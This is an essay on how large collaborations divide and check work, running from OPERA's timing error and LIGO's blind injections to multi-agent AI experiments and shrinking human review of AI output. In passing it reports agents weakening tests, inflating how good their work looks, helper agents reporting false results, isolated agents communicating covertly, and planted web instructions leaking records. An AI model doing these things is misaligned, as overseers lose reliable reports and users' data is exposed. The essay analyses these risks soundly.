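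*OPERA* (Strassler 2012), a physicist's account based largely on the collaboration's own slides, traces the error to an optical fibre. A laser pulse carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface through 8.3 kilometres of fibre to a box underground. The box turned the light into a voltage, and OPERA's master clock registered the pulse when the voltage reached five volts. Because the fibre was not fully screwed into the box, less light got in and the voltage rose more slowly. The clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late, so everything that reached the detector seemed to come early.

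The clock had a second fault, which worked in the opposite direction. It drifted by 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle of data, so arrivals near the end of a cycle looked later than they were. The neutrinos came early in the cycle, when the drift was small and cancelled little of the first error. If they had been spread evenly over the cycle, the drift would have removed about half of the effect.

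In the autumn OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same answer. This was good evidence that the data analysis was sound, but both measurements depended on the same fibre. OPERA's members had spent those months checking their analysis and their calculations in relativity. Many of the questions from other physicists were probably about the same things, since, as Strassler points out, no outsider could have guessed that a fibre was loose in its socket. In December OPERA's members repeated a timing measurement last made in 2007. The delay had grown from about 41,000 to 41,075 nanoseconds, and it returned to its earlier value when they tightened the fibre.

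The people in charge of the timing did not regularly repeat that measurement, though they could have done so at any time. Strassler thought they should have repeated it every year. He also notes that measuring the neutrino speed was a small part of OPERA's programme, so most members did not work on it directly.

A neighbouring group could also have found the fault. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes passed through both OPERA and LVD, another detector in the laboratory. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 of them in about 1,200 days of data. They took 616 nanoseconds on average to travel between the detectors, but individual times varied by about 74, so a single muon revealed little. Averaging reduces the uncertainty by the square root of the number of muons. A year would bring about 90, which gives an uncertainty of 74/√90, or about 8 nanoseconds, so a shift of 73 would have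 been obvious.

Each collaboration held half of the evidence, and OPERA compared the halves only after its announcement. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) presented the comparison on behalf of both groups and showed that OPERA's timing had been wrong from August 2008 to December 2011. The corrected version of OPERA's paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

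### How a collaboration checks a result

Particle physicists have ways of checking work that most of them did not do themselves. According to the ATLAS web page that Merz and Sorgner quote, everything the collaboration publishes first goes through "rigorous review and fact-checking". CMS has similar rules.

An analysis begins with a small team in a working group, such as the physicists who looked for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. The team depends on other groups for detector calibration and much of the simulation. It describes its method in an internal note. A committee of members who did not do the analysis reviews the note and can ask for more tests.

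The team also blinds its analysis, which means hiding the part of the data where a signal might appear until the method is fixed. In the two-photon search, physicists calculate a mass from each pair of photons, and a new particle shows up as a bump on a smooth curve. If they could see the bump while deciding which photons are good enough to count, they might unconsciously favour rules that made it bigger.

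An excess of three standard deviations (three sigma) arises by chance about once in 740 searches. A team that tried 20 independent sets of rules and kept the best result would see one about once in 38. In practice, the sets of rules overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but the team could not easily calculate it. With blinding, the physicists settle the rules using simulated collisions and the data on either side of the hidden region.

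Blinding was especially useful in the search for the Higgs boson because physicists already knew where to look in the 2012 data. By December 2011 both collaborations had seen hints of a particle with a mass of around 125 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton. CMS fixed and formally approved its methods before examining the signal region in mid-June 2012, about three weeks before the announcement on 4 July.

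Before ATLAS or CMS submits a paper, its members can comment on the draft, and the team has to answer their comments. Interlaced knowledge helps here too, because a muon specialist can point out that the team has misunderstood the muon data. But thousands of readers may each assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, as Fermilab's four groups of reviewers perhaps did.

The last check on each experiment's result was the other experiment. In the papers that followed, ATLAS gave the particle's mass as 126.0 GeV and CMS as 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The difference of 0.7 is less than the combined uncertainty of about 0.9. In each experiment, the chance that ordinary background would produce an excess that large was less than one in three million. ATLAS measures photons with liquid argon and CMS with crystals, so a bad cable in one detector could not have affected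 the other's result.

These checks catch different errors. OPERA had analysed its first neutrino data blind, deliberately using out-of-date timing corrections until the method was final, but this did not reveal the problem with the fibre. Comparing two detectors would have revealed it, but such a comparison can't rule out chance. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The excess disappeared when the collaborations had more data. ATLAS and CMS also use the same collider and much of the same theory, so they could share a mistake.

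### A false signal in LIGO

LIGO is a pair of American detectors built to find gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that stretch and squeeze distances by tiny amounts. As another kind of check, a few people could secretly add a false signal by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when.

On 16 September 2010 a small team secretly injected a false gravitational-wave signal into the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Search software found it within minutes, and the collaboration alerted astronomers so that they could point telescopes at the apparent source, near the constellation Canis Major. Members called the signal the Big Dog. They spent months ruling out other causes, estimated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper claiming a detection. In March 2011 the leaders opened an envelope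 in front of the collaboration and revealed that the signal was false.

The test checked the instruments, the software, the committees and the members' willingness to claim a detection together, much as pressurising a full row of magnets tested parts that Fermilab had tried only one at a time. LIGO had run a similar test in 2007. When the collaboration learned about 18 months later that the signal was false, it had still not claimed a detection. The instruments and software had found the signal, but the members were too cautious to say so, and a test of the equipment alone would not have shown this.

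Such tests take hundreds of people months of work on an event that didn't happen. They also check only for the kinds of signal their designers think of. If real gravitational waves had been very different from what theory predicted, LIGO could have found every false signal and still missed the real ones. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, some members initially thought it was another test.

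### Who knows that the result is right?

A physicist whose name is on one of the Higgs papers has not examined most of the evidence for the particle. The American philosopher John Hardwig discussed this situation in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using as his example a physics paper with 99 authors about the lifetime of charmed particles. No one person could have done the work, which involved looking through about 2.5 million pictures, and Hardwig noted that many of the authors would not know how the group had arrived at a particular number.

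This is awkward for the traditional view that people know something only if they have good evidence for it themselves. Suppose Anna has checked the calibration, Ben uses it to calculate the photons' energies, and Carla uses Ben's energies to conclude that a new particle exists. Carla has reason to think Ben is reliable, and Ben has reason to think Anna is, but neither has the other person's evidence. If knowledge requires having all the evidence, nobody knows that the particle exists. Hardwig thought it more reasonable to say that Carla can know it without all the evidence, or that the three of them know it as a group.

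*The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) argues that trust can be more basic than data, because scientists often have data only by trusting the colleagues who supplied them. Carla therefore depends on Ben's character as well as his skill. He has to be honest, competent and careful, and to recognise the limits of what he knows.

The OPERA case suggests that good character is not enough. According to Strassler, its members were good scientists who made an honest mistake, and they trusted a 2007 measurement that was no longer correct. Procedures such as blinding can catch errors that good character does not, though Carla still has to trust that her colleagues kept the data hidden.

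The idea that a group can know what none of its members knows comes in several versions. For Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to it as a body. Authors do this when they sign a paper, but signing doesn't make the belief correct, as the signed OPERA paper shows. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that a group that votes on each question separately can accept a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a result is sound only if its calibration, background estimate and statistics are all sound, and three reviewers each doubt a different one. Each part passes by two votes to one, so the panel accepts a result that every reviewer thinks is wrong. This is a good reason to let one member with a specific objection hold up a paper, however the others vote.

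Others think of the whole experiment, including its instruments and procedures, as doing the thinking. Merz and Sorgner cite the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who wrote of an experiment's "constant humming" with itself, about itself. On this view, a collaboration knows something if its way of working reliably leads to the truth and corrects mistakes. But someone still has to bring the evidence together. For about two years before the announcement, OPERA and LVD had enough muon data between them to reveal the timing error, and it would be odd to say that the two groups together knew about it before anyone compared the records.

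Even if a group can know something, someone has to answer for its errors. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argued that accountability breaks down when expertise is spread so widely that nobody can follow all the choices behind a result. Some of those choices involve values as well as technique. For example, a physicist who sets a strict rule for accepting photons reduces the risk of a false discovery but increases the risk of missing a real one. Colleagues who receive only the selected photons may not notice that she has made this choice for them.

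They suggested that a collaboration needs a model of itself, describing how the work fits together, what interests and values its members have, and how these might affect the result. Physicists already make a similar model of their detector when they estimate how each component could cause errors. But whoever built and updated the model of the collaboration would need to understand a great deal about everyone's work, so the proposal brings back some of the need for an integrator.

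Institutions and leaders have often answered for errors they didn't make personally. Fermilab's director accepted the blame for the broken supports, offered CERN whatever help it needed and asked outsiders to investigate. OPERA's spokesperson and its physics coordinator resigned their positions in March 2012. Strassler thought the resignations were not inappropriate, and he blamed the two less for the fibre than for announcing a sensational result before the collaboration had finished the basic checks.

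## What happens when AI systems are given the pieces

Any member of OPERA could have asked when someone had last measured the delay in the timing fibre, but a worker who sees only one small step may not know that the fibre exists. In 2018 and 2019 Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, tried to find out how much such workers could do together. It used the term factored cognition for splitting the thinking on a hard problem into short steps and giving each one to someone who knows almost nothing about the rest. Ought hoped that AI systems would eventually do the steps, but it used people because the language models of the time could not reason about open-ended questions.

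### Ought's isolated workers

Ought (2018) described two web applications for these experiments. In Mosaic, a person received a question, broke it into smaller ones and passed these to other people, who could break them up again. Relay dropped this structure and let people find their own ways of dividing the work. People took ten-minute turns on a maths problem, building on what earlier workers had left. Solving one problem required a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

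Most problems were harder to divide. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explained that any interestingly complex task needed an extremely large tree of questions. In March 2019, Ought stopped splitting the tasks and began splitting the work of checking answers, which is often easier. For example, checking a finished sudoku is faster than solving one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, but the experts might disagree about those answers too, so each question went to a new judge with the same limits. If every judge asked all six, there would be 258 questions after three rounds. One real tree of questions grew to 42 questions and 195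 assignments, shared among 22 people, and the original question was still unanswered after more than two months. Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but the players mostly found tricks that suited music reviews.

Ought (2020) then reported a simpler test, using 49 of Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert who had read the review wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and at least four judges assessed every step. If any step looked weak, the whole claim counted as false.

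With the best settings, this method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was right about 69 percent of the claims, compared with 51 percent for rejecting them all. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other configurations it tried scored 55 and 59 percent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also could not show that longer arguments worked better than short ones, although the approach depends on being able to add more steps.

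The judges accepted one false claim, that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations they saw called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit, but the critic meant immature adults. Clues such as one character's college degree were scattered through the review, and no short quotation could contain them all. Ought also examined nine false claims that judges accepted under one of the weaker settings. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that some necessary evidence was missing.

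Ought finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters. When Evans (2020) shared the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive. That seems fair, because Ought hadn't found a reliable way for people with so little context to judge a long argument, but it hadn't shown that they can't. Human workers were too slow to finish the big trees that might have settled the question.

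Computers can finish large trees of subproblems, but they can make mistakes at any step. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. GPT-3 did much better working in steps than answering at once, but its accuracy still fell from 66 percent with one level of nesting to 39 percent with two and 17 percent with three. Every step had to be right. A worker who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 36 percent of the time, unless someone catches the errors.

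### One agent or several?

By 2025 AI agents could search the web, edit files and run programs, and developers had begun to put several of them to work on one task. In many comparisons, the team had better instructions or more computing than the single agent, so it was hard to tell what the extra agents contributed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to fix this by giving single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

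Kim and colleagues built four types of team. In the independent team, the agents never communicated, and a final step simply put their outputs together. In the centralised team, a lead agent divided the task, checked the parts and combined them. The decentralised team had no leader, and its members debated with one another. The hybrid team had a lead agent and also let members talk to one another. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. The worst team's results in the first three rows are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues reported.

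| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Routine office work | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Computer administration | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

Averaged over all tasks, teams made almost no difference, but the financial and crafting tasks gave opposite results. To analyse a merger, one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could study the effect on its operations, all without waiting for each other. Even the team whose agents worked independently did much better than a single agent on the financial tasks, so most of the gain did not depend on the agents talking to each other.

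Crafting is different because each move changes the situation for the next one. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful. The teams that communicated did better than the independent one, but all of them did far worse than the single agent.

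Kim and colleagues also scored the tasks for complexity, and the financial and crafting tasks scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why performance rose so much on the financial tasks and fell on the crafting tasks. Simon would presumably have said that the financial tasks were nearly decomposable and the crafting tasks were not. The crafting result also partly reflects a bad decision to divide the work, because the experiment required a team even for making one wall, which a sensible manager wouldn't have assigned to three people.

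### How far to trust the numbers

Kim and colleagues put the teams' overhead, or extra work, at 58 percent for the independent team, 263 percent for the decentralised one, 285 percent for the centralised one and 515 percent for the hybrid. They calculated that to match a single agent, a team needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write and that companies charge for.

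The researchers' most striking figure is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. This is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how often teams failed. On average, independent teams completed 37.0 percent of tasks and single agents 46.6 percent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0 versus 53.4 percent). The estimate also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for the other measures.

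They also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to do harm when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This makes sense, since a team has less to add when one agent is nearly good enough. But the best team beat the single agent at routine office work, even though the single agent had succeeded 63 percent of the time. Chance could also produce some of the pattern, because when a single agent scores unusually high by luck, the team compared with it will probably look worse even if teams have no real effect.

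The software results call for particular caution because each model attempted only 20 of these tasks with each arrangement. Across eight models, the single agent and the best team differed by less than two tasks out of 160. The results suggest that teams didn't help much, but not that they hurt.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their data that picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out cases but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. The formula is much better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting how well it will do. The strongest models available now are well ahead of the ones they tested. If the rule of thumb holds, better models will more often make a team unnecessary on the same tasks. But people will also give better models longer tasks, some of which won't fit in one agent's context.

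### Anthropic's researchers and Cognition's programmers

In June 2025 two AI companies published apparently opposite advice. One of them, Anthropic, described the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the search and sends other agents to research different parts of the question at the same time. Each one reads a great deal and sends back a summary. According to ZenML, a machine-learning software company, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2 percent better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks.

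The best team in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did only 9 percent better than a single agent at finding information on the web. The two tests used different questions, but token budgets probably explain a large part of the difference. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, though the gap between a team and a single agent must be smaller, since a single agent also uses more than a chat. The gain is still real, because an agent can hold only so much text at once, and using several is a practical way to use more tokens on a question. But a customer who wants to know whether dividing the work helped should compare systems that cost the same.

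Anthropic also said that teams were poorly suited to tasks where all the agents had to share the same context or depended heavily on each other, and that most programming tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel than research did.

Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued against teams of agents altogether in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), giving two principles, "Share context" and "Actions carry implicit decisions". His example was a copy of Flappy Bird, a simple game in which a bird flies between pipes. If one agent builds the background and another builds the bird, both might do what they were asked, but the first might draw scenery in the style of a different game and the second might make a bird that doesn't look or move as it should. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025),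 the host compared passing work between agents to a game of telephone, in which the message changes a little each time.

The second principle explains why a better interface isn't always enough. Whoever divides the game could specify the size of the bird and the gap between the pipes, but an agent makes hundreds of small choices that nobody thought to specify. The other agents need to know about the choices that affect them, and it's hard to predict which ones will. Parnas had recommended hiding the decisions most likely to change. Yan argues that if agents hide all their decisions, some will conflict.

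The two companies don't disagree as much as their headlines suggest. Research agents mostly read, so two can use the same page without getting in each other's way, but programming agents write, and one's changes can break another's work. *Multi-Agents*, a later follow-up by Yan, describes which multi-agent systems work for Cognition. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), an investor's guide, summarises the new rule as letting extra agents research or review as long as only one writes. That is close to the surgical team Brooks described, in which one programmer writes the code and everyone else helps.

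Most comparisons so far left out the user. Kim and colleagues gave their agents complete tasks, whereas a customer asking for help may change her mind, leave something out or do part of the job herself. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that researchers derived the existing scaling principles without a user, and concludes that when agents serve users, the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a team of agents. If one agent talks to the customer and another does the work, the second knows only what the first passes on.

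Testing each agent separately would miss such failures, much as testing single magnets at Fermilab missed the force on a connected row. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating the whole system, but notes that this is expensive because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results each time. Developers may also add agents or change the connections between them after testing.

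### Proofs that a computer can check

Ought's judges had to rely on their own judgement at every step, and they disagreed. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the checking instead. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 partly to see whether computer checking would let many people and programs work on one problem without trusting each other.

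The project studied magmas, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members to get a third, and no other requirements. Some magmas obey laws, such as the commutative law, x·y = y·x. The project listed 4,694 simple laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

Each question has a yes or no answer that someone can prove. One counterexample is enough to prove a no. For example, taking the average of two numbers obeys the commutative law, because the order doesn't matter. But it breaks the associative law, (x·y)·z = x·(y·z), because (0·0)·4 = 2 and 0·(0·4) = 1. The commutative law therefore doesn't imply the associative law. If a magma obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, then none of the 100 implies any of the 4,594, which settles 100 × 4,594 = 459,400 questions.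 Proofs of yes answers can also settle other questions, since if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

Contributors submitted their results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The organisers could therefore trust a proof from an amateur, or thousands produced overnight by a computer, without reading them. Volunteers and programs had answered all 22 million questions by 2025. Most of the automated work came from older theorem-proving programs, which needed much less computing power than language models and could already do most of what the language models could. So the project is better evidence about dividing work than about the abilities of recent AI.

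It was an unusually good problem to divide. Every question had the same form, answering one could never invalidate the answer to another, and Lean could confirm each piece separately, much like the clicks in Simon's safe. People still had to choose the laws, write them in Lean, and decide how contributions should fit together. Automated methods also left a small number of hard questions, which took people months and sometimes required new kinds of magma. Lean can't check whether a question is worth asking, or whether a statement means what its author intended. If someone had copied a law wrongly, Lean would have accepted valid proofs about the wrong law.

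### Half a million lines in eleven days

A much larger claim about AI agents concerns Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported that agents had ported its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The figures are Sumner's own, and he had a commercial interest in the result because Anthropic, which sells programming agents, bought Bun in December 2025.

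At that speed the agents got through almost 49,000 lines a day. The engineer could not have checked the code by reading it, because he would have had to read 68 lines a minute for 12 hours a day. The port therefore depended on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare what it does with what it should do.

A port suits this approach well because the program already exists. Bun's developers had spent years deciding what it should do and how its parts should fit together, and the agents could copy those decisions. An agent that was unsure how a part should behave could check the old version, which Yan's Flappy Bird agents could not do. Porting a program quickly does not show that agents could have divided up and written the same program from scratch.

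A test shows only that the program gave the right result in the situation the test set up. Some faults appear only when two operations finish in an unusual order, which might happen once in 10,000 runs. Others, such as security holes, might appear only when an attacker sends a carefully chosen input. Users also come to rely on odd behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. CERN's power tests had the same limitation, since two sectors of the collider passed despite having bad joints.

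In a job this large, even good tests can miss dozens of mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents made one mistake in every 100 lines and the tests caught 99 percent of them. Of more than 5,000 mistakes, 54 would remain, and someone would still have to find them. Tests are also less reliable if the agents that write the code can change them, since weakening a test is sometimes easier than fixing the fault. And passing tests doesn't show whether the people who maintain Bun will understand the new code well enough to change it next year.

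### How agents differ from human workers

People who divide work among agents seldom share Groves's need for secrecy. They can give every agent the whole plan, the other agents' notes and the purpose of the work, which Feynman's technicians learned only by special permission. But a company might sensibly keep a customer's medical records away from an agent that also reads unknown websites, because someone could plant instructions on one of those sites to make the agent reveal the records.

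Sharing context still uses resources, though. If a lead agent gives ten helpers the same 100,000 tokens of background, they have to read a million tokens between them before they start. An agent can also hold only a limited amount, so the more background it gets, the less room it has for its own work. A summary is shorter, but someone has to decide what to leave out. Groves had the same difficulty, and removing the secrecy doesn't solve it.

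Oppenheimer couldn't run Los Alamos five times and keep the best result, but a developer can easily give the same piece of a problem to five agents. If each has a 30 percent chance of success and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. This helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Checking a Lean proof takes seconds, but to know which of five merger summaries to believe, a person might have to redo most of the research, and the most common answer could still be wrong.

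The attempts won't be fully independent either, because copies of one model have learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spots, it could be nearly one in ten. Repeating a DNA read with the same chemistry had the same weakness. A developer can use a model from another company, but different companies' models also learn from much of the same text.

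Copies of a model don't compete for promotion or funding, so some people expect them to work together better than humans do. The lack of competition should remove some problems, since an agent has no career to protect by hiding a weakness in its piece. Training may still have taught it to make its work look better than it is, though, and two agents with the same goal can still lack each other's information. Rivalry also led the calorimeter groups at ATLAS to learn a great deal about each other's designs, and identical agents would need some other reason to look for faults in each other's work.

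Developers can't assume that an agent will raise a problem outside its task. Segrè asked about the uranium solution at Oak Ridge although he had gone there to check something else. An agent may do the same if it notices something, but a developer who asks only for a finished piece may get only that. A helper agent's work also often ends when it returns its answer, and Anthropic said in 2025 that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. Developers can ask each agent to list any possible problems it noticed, but a person or another agent then has to read the list. People don't always speak up either, as the four reviews of Fermilab's magnets showed, but a physicist with a doubt can think it over and bring it up at lunch a week later.

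Keeping agents apart can also be hard. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another. A developer who counts five agents' answers as five pieces of evidence needs to know that the agents worked separately.

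## Whether people can remain the integrators of AI work

When agents work on the pieces, somebody still has to choose how to divide the problem, notice when two results don't fit, divide the work again if necessary, and decide whether the whole is right. Several measurements from 2026 give some idea of how much of this people still do, though many come from the companies that build the AI systems.

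### Who chooses the work

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents had reached the level of a research intern, meaning that they could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

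OpenAI made these measurements itself. It used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. It also reported that high-level planning made up a very small share of the text its agents produced. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while its code might run to thousands of lines.

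By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of its research staff worked. A researcher with an average share would be responsible for nearly 25 hours of agents' work each day, more than one person could watch even with no other work to do.

Anthropic rated its own research on a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, which is level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. At that level, a person still gives the instruction and supervises, and Claude doesn't choose the problem. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude would have to identify the problem itself to reach level 5, and Anthropic found no work of that kind. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other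 internal records, which could miss corrections made in conversation.

Between August and October 2026, METR, an outside organization, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, but that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of the conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

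The division of labour looks similar outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This may be because dividing a problem well takes knowledge of it, but experts may also bring tasks that suit agents better.

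### Noticing a dead end

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of agents working without a human integrator. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of computing to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. The model could give parts of the work to helper agents. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

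The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One author, Viet Nguyen, said his agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed.

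As integrators, the agents were good at checking results but bad at judging their own plans. Helper agents reported false results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. But neither lead agent could tell when its whole plan had failed. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, began writing a paper arguing that none could work. It could have started a new helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely did this.

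The agents could also send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found nearly all the same failures. Still, the study covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, and the agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to publish. The researchers point out that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work, and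 stronger models may do better.

Anthropic's own figures are more favourable to AI. According to the website gentic.news, the company compared its best model's choice of the next step in a research session with a person's choice. The model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But the agents in the other study also took sensible next steps, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a check. A researcher can always take the best next step and still spend a week on an approach they should have abandoned on the first day.

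The graders could recognise the bad papers because they had worked on the same questions for months. Grading took experts days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. If agents do most of the research in future, fewer people may have the experience to judge it.

### What reviewers stopped reading

In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. He measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review and been added to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only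 1.5 times.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If the percentages refer to the same periods as the totals, then for every 100 changes in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, and people reviewed 211 of them, more than twice the earlier 89. Even so, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

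Much of the extra reviewing was approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Some silent approvals might have followed a careful reading, but it is hard to believe that all did.

But the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or perhaps the human reviews had mostly prevented problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody can maintain. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can't rule out a slower decline. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its engineers spent on it, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

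Other evidence suggests the problem extends beyond this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which summarises earlier studies, notes that many pull requests written by AI get no review. When people get involved, they often steer the agent instead of checking the code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Amdahl's law shows why this matters. Suppose review takes 20 percent of the time on a project and everything else takes 80. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 percent of its old time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. Going faster than that would require faster review or less of it.

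Mathematicians face the same pressure. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI, and a computer had formally checked only some of them. If, for illustration, half still needed a human reader and each took two days, one mathematician would need about three years to read them. Checking the proofs by computer would save most of that time, though someone would still have to read the formal statements.

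### When one person falls behind

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a person can spend six hours a day on integration, and needs ten minutes to check a piece and five to check that two pieces fit together. If the pieces are independent, the person can check 36 a day. If each piece has to fit with four others, there are two interfaces for every piece, since two pieces share each one. Each piece then takes 20 minutes and the limit falls to 18. If every piece might affect every other, n pieces take

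10n + 5·n(n − 1)/2 minutes

and the limit is ten, because an eleventh would bring the total to 385 minutes.

If the person runs four agents for eight hours and each finishes a piece every half hour, they produce 64 pieces a day. If each piece has to fit with four others, the person falls 46 pieces behind each day. By the end of a five-day week, 230 pieces are waiting, which would take almost 13 days to check. The person could keep up with only one agent, and only if nothing goes wrong. If one piece in five has to be redone, checking the new version and its four interfaces takes another 30 minutes. This adds an average of six minutes per piece and reduces the number the person can check to 13 a day, fewer than one agent produces.

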